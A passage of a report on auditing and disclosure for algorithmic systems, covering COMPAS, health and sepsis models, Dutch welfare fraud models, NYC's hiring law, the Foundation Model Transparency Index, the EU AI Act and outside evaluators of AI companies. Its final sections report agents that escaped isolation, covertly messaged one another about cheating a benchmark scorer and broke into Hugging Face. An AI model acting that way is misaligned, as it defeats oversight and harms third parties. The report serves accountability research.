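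The mistake hardly affects the share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score, because that figure leaves out reoffenders. It does affect the figures that support Northpointe. If a quarter of the reoffenders in the table should not be there, and their scores were typical of reoffenders, the reoffending rate among Black defendants with a medium or high score would be 56% instead of 63%. The reoffending rates of 51% and 39% in Chouldechova's analysis come from the same data, so they are probably too high as well.

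### What the secret formula prevented

Other researchers could find ProPublica's mistakes because it had published its data and code. They could not check COMPAS in the same way because Northpointe told ProPublica the basics of its formula, including that it considers education and employment, but kept the calculations secret.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of Northpointe's formula. The company's guide for practitioners presents the risk of violence as a weighted sum of several factors, including age. If that were exact, each extra year of age would lower the score by the same amount. They tested this using the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record. Plotted against age, these scores formed a curve instead of a straight line. On the general reoffending scale,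 each year lowered the raw score by about 0.056 points up to age 33, and by only 0.021 after 50.

Northpointe answered that the guide gives an informal description and is not a technical document. Rudin and colleagues quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) and point out that the description is an equation.

The shape of the curve matters because ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal record and later reoffending. ProPublica's regression put everyone under 25 in one age group. If COMPAS gives 19-year-olds much higher scores than 24-year-olds, and the Black defendants in that group are younger on average, some of the effect of age will appear in the regression as an effect of race. Black defendants in Broward County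 were younger overall; their median age was 27, compared with 33 for white defendants.

Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS may depend only weakly on race once age and criminal record are taken into account. This remains a hypothesis, because they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use that are used in the scores. They also dismiss ProPublica's comparison of error rates, which seems to go too far. They show that a rule predicting a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under also wrongly flags Black defendants more often, by about 10 percentage points. This helps explain COMPAS's 21-point gap, but people who were wrongly flagged are still harmed, whatever the cause.

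Secrecy also makes it hard to challenge an individual score. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He later found the error on his form, but without the formula he could not show that it had changed the result. Rudin and colleagues found other scores that look wrong. One man had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, but received the lowest possible score for violence. They suspect missing or mistyped inputs, but only someone with the formula and the original answers could confirm this.

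Such errors may be common, though less so than the questionnaire's length suggests. If clerks entered 1% of answers wrongly, about three-quarters of people would have at least one error in their answers to COMPAS's 137 questions. But the company, now trading as equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that it uses most of the questions to assess people's needs, not their risk. The violence score uses at most 26, so about 23% of people would have an error that could affect that score.

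Northpointe says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring logic. Agencies could therefore check suspicious scores themselves, but the people they score cannot. Publishing the formula would make errors easier to find, though it would not prevent them. In California, after someone mistyped a defendant's criminal record into a simple scoring system, the court released the defendant, who killed a bystander before trial.

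### A health care score that predicted cost

Many US hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing care and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to choose the patients. Such software scores about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product with the help of a large academic hospital. They had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, the data that went into the scores, the outcome the model was trained to predict, and the patients' later health and costs.

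The model did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

| Patients with similar risk scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

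Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, but their care cost about the same. The model had been trained to predict medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients need more expensive care, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both races. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

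Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees specialists regularly, and their care costs $12,000 a year. The other has trouble getting to appointments, and their care costs $8,000. A model that predicts these costs perfectly will rank the second person as less in need of help. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work, childcare and distrust of doctors could have kept some patients in their study from getting care, even though all of them had insurance.

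The researchers used two methods to estimate the effect of correcting this disparity. In the first, a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how large the disparity was, but no hospital could achieve it directly, because the simulation used health records from the year the model was supposed to predict.

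They also trained new models on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a developer could achieve by changing only the prediction target. The change makes the model less useful to a hospital that wants to control spending, because the patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those ranked highest by the chronic conditions model.

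Doctors, who could overrule the software, corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had picked patients at random at each score, the share would have been 18.3%. Picking the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

An auditor with only scores and costs would have concluded that the model was fair. An industry evaluation of the ten most widely used products, including this one, assessed how well they predicted costs, so it could not have exposed the problem. The researchers found the disparity using health records and traced it to the prediction target. They then used the input data to test a remedy. They did not need the model's parameters for any of these steps.

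### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model in 2018 that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, based on three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that University of Michigan researchers then tested the model on records of 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63.

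Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%) at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, about one in eight of whom had sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group for whom an alert would have been most useful.

Epic and the Michigan researchers had measured sepsis differently. Epic had identified it from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise about whether and when it began. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but more records would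 not have helped if they recorded the wrong outcome.

The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so a high score may only reflect that suspicion. A hospital can check this by comparing the time of each alert with the time of the first treatment, which requires detailed records but not access to the model.

One hospital's result may not apply elsewhere. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. But the systematic review found an average AUROC of 0.65 across three independent studies, so the Michigan result was not an outlier.

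### The new sepsis model in 2026

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and ran both versions on the same patients.

| Version | Who tested it | AUROC |
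|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic, three sites | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | University of Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 |
| 1 | Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Epic, three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.82–0.92 |

This time the independent results broadly agreed with Epic's, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. But Epic's figures were still not easy for outsiders to find or check. Wong and colleagues cite a video meeting with Epic staff in February 2025 as the source for them.

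False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The right threshold also varied widely, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

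The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The new version cannot reliably score people in their first hour at the hospital unless a blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues excluded those who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

Results also depend on whether an auditor evaluates patients or individual scores. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), many studies evaluate patients, for example by taking each one's highest score. But a nurse sees one score at a time and has to decide whether to act. Wong and colleagues found that, over a whole hospital stay, the new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 by patient but only 0.72 to 0.83 by individual score. Developers should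 report both, because the patient-level figure can make a tool look more useful than it is at the bedside.

Wong and colleagues also compared performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found no major differences beyond those associated with each group's rate of sepsis. However, they counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the audit leaves out those cases, much as the cost data in the health care score left out unmet needs.

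In August 2025, Epic said that more than 100 organisations still used the original version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, used the new one.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model from 2017 to 2021 to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. In 2023, the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an analysis of the model. They had obtained the model and its training data, which described people the city had investigated.

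Because the reporters had the model, they could invent a welfare recipient, change one characteristic and see how the risk score changed. Scores tended to be higher for women, parents and people who did not speak fluent Dutch. A list of the model's inputs would have shown that it used such characteristics, but not whether each one raised or lowered the score, or by how much.

The training data gave the reporters realistic profiles, which they could use to estimate how those changes would affect a person's rank and chance of investigation. An increase of 0.05 in a person's score for being a parent, for example, would matter much more if thousands of people were within 0.05 of the cutoff for an investigation than if hardly anyone was. The reporters could also examine whose data the model had been trained on. Past investigations are a poor sample of all recipients if officials scrutinized some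 groups more than others.

Because many of the inputs are related, changing only one in a simulation like this can create a person who is unlikely to exist, such as someone who speaks no Dutch but whose other records describe a fluent speaker. The test also shows only how the model responds to an input. To learn how often the city wrongly investigated real people in each group, an auditor would also need the results of investigations, ideally including some of people chosen at random.

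### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems when developing Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for closer investigation. The city chose a readable type of model with 15 inputs, left out characteristics such as gender and nationality, consulted outsiders and tested it for bias before use. In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an account of the project based on the model, its documentation and the city's test results.

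The first version of the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers gave some training records more weight than others, which reduced the difference in tests on past data. But when the city piloted the model on real applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding problem applications. The city ended the project because it could not show that the model was fairer or more effective than its existing process.

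If Amsterdam had published only its tests on past data, outsiders would probably have concluded that the correction had worked. The pilot was more informative because it covered new applicants and let the city compare the model's selections with investigators' findings. Neither openness nor any measure of bias could settle whether the city should have built the model. A council representing welfare recipients objected to it throughout, partly because it treated applicants as suspects.

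### The five audits compared

| System | What outsiders had | What they found | What they would have missed with less |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Scores, race and later arrests, but no formula | Different error rates for Black and white defendants, with similar reoffending rates at a given score | Without arrest records, the difference in errors |
| Health care risk score | Scores, inputs, the prediction target, costs and health records | Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the model predicted cost | Without health records, the disparity; without the prediction target, its cause |
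| Epic sepsis model | Scores and hospital records, but no model | The first version performed far worse than Epic reported; the second matched Epic's figures but raised many false alarms | Without independent hospital records, the gap between reported and actual performance |
| Rotterdam's fraud model | The model and its training data | Higher risk scores for women, parents and people without fluent Dutch | Without the model, the effect of each characteristic; without the training data, its effect on a realistic person's rank |
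| Amsterdam's Smart Check | The model, documentation, and results from tests and a live pilot | Bias that the developers had reduced in tests reappeared against other groups | Without the pilot results, the failure of the correction |

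## Counts of what organisations disclose

In these five audits, outsiders had access to individual records or the model itself. Usually they have only the documents that an organisation publishes. Researchers have therefore counted what employers, developers of general-purpose models and makers of medical devices disclose. A count can cover hundreds of organisations, but it records only whether an item is present, not whether it is true, useful or read by anyone.

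### What a reader can check in a model card

Two kinds of document have become common. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet in 2018. It describes a dataset, including who collected it, how, and what it contains. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. It describes a trained model, including its intended use and its test results, overall and for different groups. The lender from the first section might publish these entries:

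| Entry | The lender's answer | What a reader can check | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card: intended use | Personal loans up to $20,000 | Whether the lender advertises larger loans | Whether it uses the model for anything else |
| Model card: version | Version 3, in use since March | Nothing | Whether version 3 makes the decisions |
| Model card: performance | Predicted default rate 9.3%, actual rate 9.3% (50 of 540 loans) | The arithmetic | Whether the count includes every loan |
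| Model card: results by group | Approved 360 of 600 in group A and 180 of 400 in group B | The adverse impact ratio of 0.75 | The counts, and how the lender assigned people to groups |
| Datasheet: contents | 8,000 past loans, no refused applicants | That the data cannot show how refused applicants would have repaid | The accuracy of the records |
| Datasheet: collection | Repayments from 2021 to 2024 | Whether the economy was unusual in those years | Whether the lender removed any records |

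If the lender left out 40 defaulted loans that it had sold to a debt collector, the true default rate would be 90 of 580, or 15.5%, but nothing in the card would look wrong. The card is still useful because a regulator who later obtains the loan records can compare them with what the lender published.

### New York City's hiring law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The audit reports adverse impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

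If a tool selects candidates, the ratio compares the groups' selection rates. If it scores them, the ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median, which can miss a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The ratio is then 1. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, and 15% of men and 5% of women score that high, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

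Readers also learn nothing about reliability, because the law doesn't require evidence that people with high scores do the job better. Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. An employer may exclude particular periods from the data if it discloses the exclusion.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) counted how many employers had published audits or notices to applicants. In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The students and researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, the figures were 14 and 12. Most of the sample came from a list of companies that had hired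 Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for employers such as restaurants or warehouses.

### Why an employer's silence is hard to interpret

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may not know about the law. It may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit it prefers not to publish, or have posted one where nobody can find it. It may also have emailed its notices to applicants. Some of these employers are complying and others are not, but an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

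The employer largely controls the second of these decisions, whether the law covers its tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, an interview 35% and references 25%, but not if the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, even though the software and its ratios stay the same. Of the 26 employers that answered a survey by the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

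The compliance rate therefore depends on how many employers used a covered tool, which outsiders don't know. If 60% of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used one, the 14 published audits would mean that about 9% of them complied. If only those 14 employers used one, the rate would be 100%.

The published results may also be unrepresentative. Of the 386 ratios in the audits, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in federal employment guidelines. But in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8.

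Employers have a financial reason to withhold unfavourable audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that used the audit as evidence could cost far more. If half of all tools had ratios below 0.8 and only employers with good results published their audits, every published audit would show ratios of at least 0.8. The data cannot prove that employers are withholding audits for this reason, but the auditors' accounts make it the most likely explanation for much of the pattern.

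Even a published audit may be of little use to applicants. The 18 employers had posted only 13 different reports, because some posted the same report as their software vendor. No report explained its results well enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. The reports also omitted a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, which mostly affected Indigenous people.

### How the city enforced the law

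In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller concluded that enforcement of the law by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, most of which never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. The staff also re-examined 32 companies that the department had reviewed and found 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. The department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

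All 32 companies had published audits, so the exercise tested the quality of published audits and provides no evidence about employers that published none. It shows that a count of published audits overstates compliance, because a published audit may not meet the law's requirements.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mainly on complaints, and applicants can't easily complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using. It agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partly, but declined to create a process for finding violations nobody had complained about.

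That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and has made algorithmic decision-making an early focus. The comptroller found that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it, although Wright and colleagues thought the law gave it no such power. An investigator who can demand to see how an employer weighs a score could find out which of the employers that disclosed nothing are covered by the law.

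### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, has too many uses for one ratio to describe. Since 2023, a group based at Stanford University has instead scored the companies that develop these models on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of the indicators, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use.

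Seven companies wrote reports about their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then respond, and these responses raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

A developer can earn a point without disclosing the information requested. If a cloud supplier holds the figure for a model's energy use, the developer can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. It can generally also earn a point by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure.

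The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points. They earned 25% for disclosing data on how people use their models and 26% for disclosing computing power. No company published detailed figures on how much people use its main model.

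The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, took the rise as evidence that greater transparency is feasible. Much of the rise came from a change of method. In 2024 the researchers asked companies for reports instead of relying on public information, and companies revealed new information on about 17 indicators each.

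The fall to 41 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers kept only nine indicators the same, made several others stricter, and added low-scoring companies such as xAI. But Amazon lost only 2 points under the same new indicators while Meta lost 29, so the changed criteria probably don't explain all of Meta's fall. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

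### Whether the disclosures help anyone assess a model

Most of the 100 indicators have little to do with whether a model works. The most relevant ones cover testing, and companies were much more willing to publish test results than what others need to check them.

| What the company disclosed | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
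| How far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 1 |
| Results showing how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 0 |

The missing information on overlap between test questions and training data makes the capability results hard to interpret. Suppose 30 of a test's 100 questions were in the training data. A model that has memorised those 30 and can answer half of the others will score 65%, although it would get only 50% on new questions. Readers cannot correct the score without knowing about the overlap.

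All 13 companies publish a log of changes to their models, which should help outsiders follow reliability over time. But six do not disclose how they number and retire versions. A researcher who tests one of their models in May may not know whether customers are using the same version in June.

The index is even less informative about fairness. None of its indicators deals specifically with differences between demographic groups, so a company could score 100 without publishing any comparison of them. Many companies publish a model card, but Wan and colleagues found that these often lack basic facts. Six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

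### Medical devices and clinical prediction tools

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for most of the AI-enabled medical devices it authorises. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reports on a review of 903 devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Clinical performance studies were available for 505 of the 903 devices (56%) at the time of clearance.

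Applied Radiology's *Gaps in Clinical Data for FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that only 28.7% of the devices' clinical studies gave separate results by sex and 23.2% by age. If each of the 505 devices with studies had one study, a doctor could compare performance for men and women on about 145 of all 903 devices, or 16%. Information on race is even scarcer, since only 3.6% of approvals for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the data.

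The gap matters most for devices meant for a particular group of patients. HMP Global Learning Network reports that researchers who examined devices for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias could not tell whether the training and test data represented people with these conditions.

These reviews measure only what the public can read. A manufacturer may have given the FDA results that do not appear in the summary, so a missing comparison does not prove that nobody made one. A published comparison also does not guarantee that a system will perform well elsewhere. Epic published accuracy figures for its first sepsis model, but the model performed worse than those figures at the University of Michigan.

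Many hospital prediction tools are part of patient record software, which comes under a separate federal rule. Since January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services has required developers of certified record software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's intended use, the data behind it, and measures of its validity and fairness. Developers may state that results from outside tests are not available. The information goes to hospital staff, not the public. In December 2025 the department proposed to abolish the requirement. Without it, a hospital would have to negotiate for this information in its contract with the developer.

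### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU is moving in the other direction, though later than it planned. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications among "high-risk" uses. The Act will require the provider, the company that develops such a system, to document it in detail. The organisation that uses the system also has duties, and a lender that builds its own model has both sets.

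| Document | Main contents | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file | Design, training data, test results, possible discriminatory effects, plans for monitoring | Regulators, on request |
| Instructions for use | Intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups | The organisation using the system and, for most systems, the public through an EU database |
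| Database entry | Intended purpose and a short description of the inputs and logic | For most systems, the public |
| Explanation of a decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected, on request |

Regulators will also be able to demand the training and test data, and the source code if documents and testing are not enough, so they could verify most of what a reader of the lender's model card has to accept without checking. Researchers and journalists will mainly see the provider's account. They could read that the model approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, if the provider chose to include this, but they could not recalculate the figures.

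The Act also sets no maximum gap between groups and requires no particular measure of fairness, so a provider could emphasise whichever measure makes its model look best. A regulator with the test data could calculate the other measures.

The right to an explanation goes further than existing EU data protection law by covering decisions that an employee makes based on a system's output, as well as those the system makes by itself. A refused loan applicant could learn, for instance, that a credit score was the main reason for the loan officer's decision.

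These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that members voted in June 2026 to postpone parts of the law, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. The new date for uses such as credit scoring and hiring is 2 December 2027. A private lender's model already in use by then will be exempt until the lender significantly changes its design, so the first technical files may cover only a minority of the models that affect applicants.

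### Arguments for secrecy

Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything, most commonly trade secrecy. A lender may spend years developing a model that a competitor could copy in a day if it were public. This justifies keeping the parameters secret, but it is a weak reason to withhold results, since approval rates of 60% and 45% reveal almost nothing about how the model works. The case for secrecy is also weaker for simple scorecards, which an outsider can often reconstruct from a few queries.

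The argument is stronger for general-purpose models, because companies compete partly on their training data and computing power. IBM still earned every point for disclosing these resources, but it sells fairly small models to businesses and probably has less to lose than a company trying to build the most capable model.

Privacy is a better reason to withhold individual records than to withhold totals. If a lender published every decision with the applicant's postcode, race and income, neighbours could identify some of the people it had refused. Totals for large groups avoid most of this risk, and the Dutch childcare case shows that they can be enough to support a finding of discrimination. But a regulator who wants to compare applicants with similar credit records needs individual data, which the lender can provide confidentially, as mortgage lenders already do with credit scores.

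A third worry is that people will game a system once they know how it works. Whether this matters depends on the input. An applicant who pays off debts to get a better score becomes a safer borrower, unlike one who only describes their job differently. Publishing a fraud detection system's exact rules could help people avoid an investigation, but publishing how often it wrongly flags people in each group would not.

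Developers can game tests too, which is a good reason for auditors to keep some of their test questions secret.

Companies also cite security as a reason for not disclosing information. Wan and colleagues think developers can describe how they protect a model from theft, in the detail the index requires, with little or no loss of security. Anthropic and Google seem to agree, since both earned the point for this indicator even though they give security as a reason for withholding other information.

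Fear of lawsuits probably explains as much silence as any of these reasons. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data, and that publishing risk tests could expose companies to claims from people their models harm. Silence for this reason doesn't benefit the public. Legislators could protect employers and developers from being sued over what they publish, which would encourage disclosure but could leave people who suffered discrimination without a remedy. A narrower protection might cover only organisations that publish a problem and fix it within a set time.

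## Access that AI companies grant to outside evaluators

A company with good reasons not to publish something can still show it to a few outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. Companies have long done this with financial auditors, and in 2026 leading AI developers began doing more of it with evaluators of their general-purpose models. The public reads the evaluators' report instead of the evidence, so the report's value depends on what the evaluators could examine and how much of it the company let them describe.

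### Audits in place of publication

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, would give independent auditors secure access to non-public information so that they could verify the most advanced AI companies' claims about safety and security. It argues that publishing more information would not be enough to show the public how far to trust these companies, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and interpreting them takes expertise. Outsiders also have reason to doubt conclusions that a company publishes about its own work. The company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would get the auditors' full report, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

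Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in it:

- At AAL-1, the best practice when the proposal appeared, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about one system.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. The proposal recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
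- At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor takes even less for granted, and at AAL-4 can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

If a company claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use, an auditor at AAL-1 might read a description of the monitoring system and test it. At AAL-2, the auditor might also search the logs and interview engineers. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to know that no other agents were running on computers the company had not mentioned. Records of how the company allocates its computing power would help, and the proposal lists them among the things auditors may need, along with model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews.

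The public would have to trust the auditors, so the proposal includes checks on them. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. An oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies, could withdraw their accreditation. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate AI companies, contributed to the proposal. They stand to benefit from more auditing, but they also have unusual experience of what companies will agree to show evaluators.

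The proposed audits would cover four categories of risk: unintended behaviour, which includes unreliable performance; misuse; theft of models or data; and social harms such as addiction. None of these categories mentions unequal treatment of groups.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's law on advanced AI, which defines reportable incidents narrowly. The only outside investigation therefore took place on terms OpenAI had agreed to. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning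 and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had given the agents a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into software through a known flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The main model involved was internal, so nobody could have discovered this by testing OpenAI's public products.

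The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI requested the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed. The question was reasonable, but the answer could also shift some blame away from the models.

The Decoder describes what METR thinks a thorough inquiry into such an incident requires. The investigators had only part of it.

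| What a thorough inquiry needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
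| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None, because training was outside the agreed scope |

The investigators also depended on OpenAI to select the data. For the first two visits, OpenAI chose about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that would tend to make attacks look more common among the agents than they were. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for use of the message board.

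The investigators checked how complete their data was by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. By the rule of three, finding all 100 would mean less than about 3% was missing. Auditors could use the same check whenever a company supplies two sets of records that should match.

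Three investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that the model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

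OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. METR took no payment apart from the credits, but it acknowledges that it needs good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

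The inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did during one week, but much weaker evidence of whether something similar will happen again, because the investigators had agreed not to examine how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. For events before and after that week, the public relies mainly on OpenAI's own 37-page report, which Fortune (2026) describes as the full account.

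### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged the same access at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

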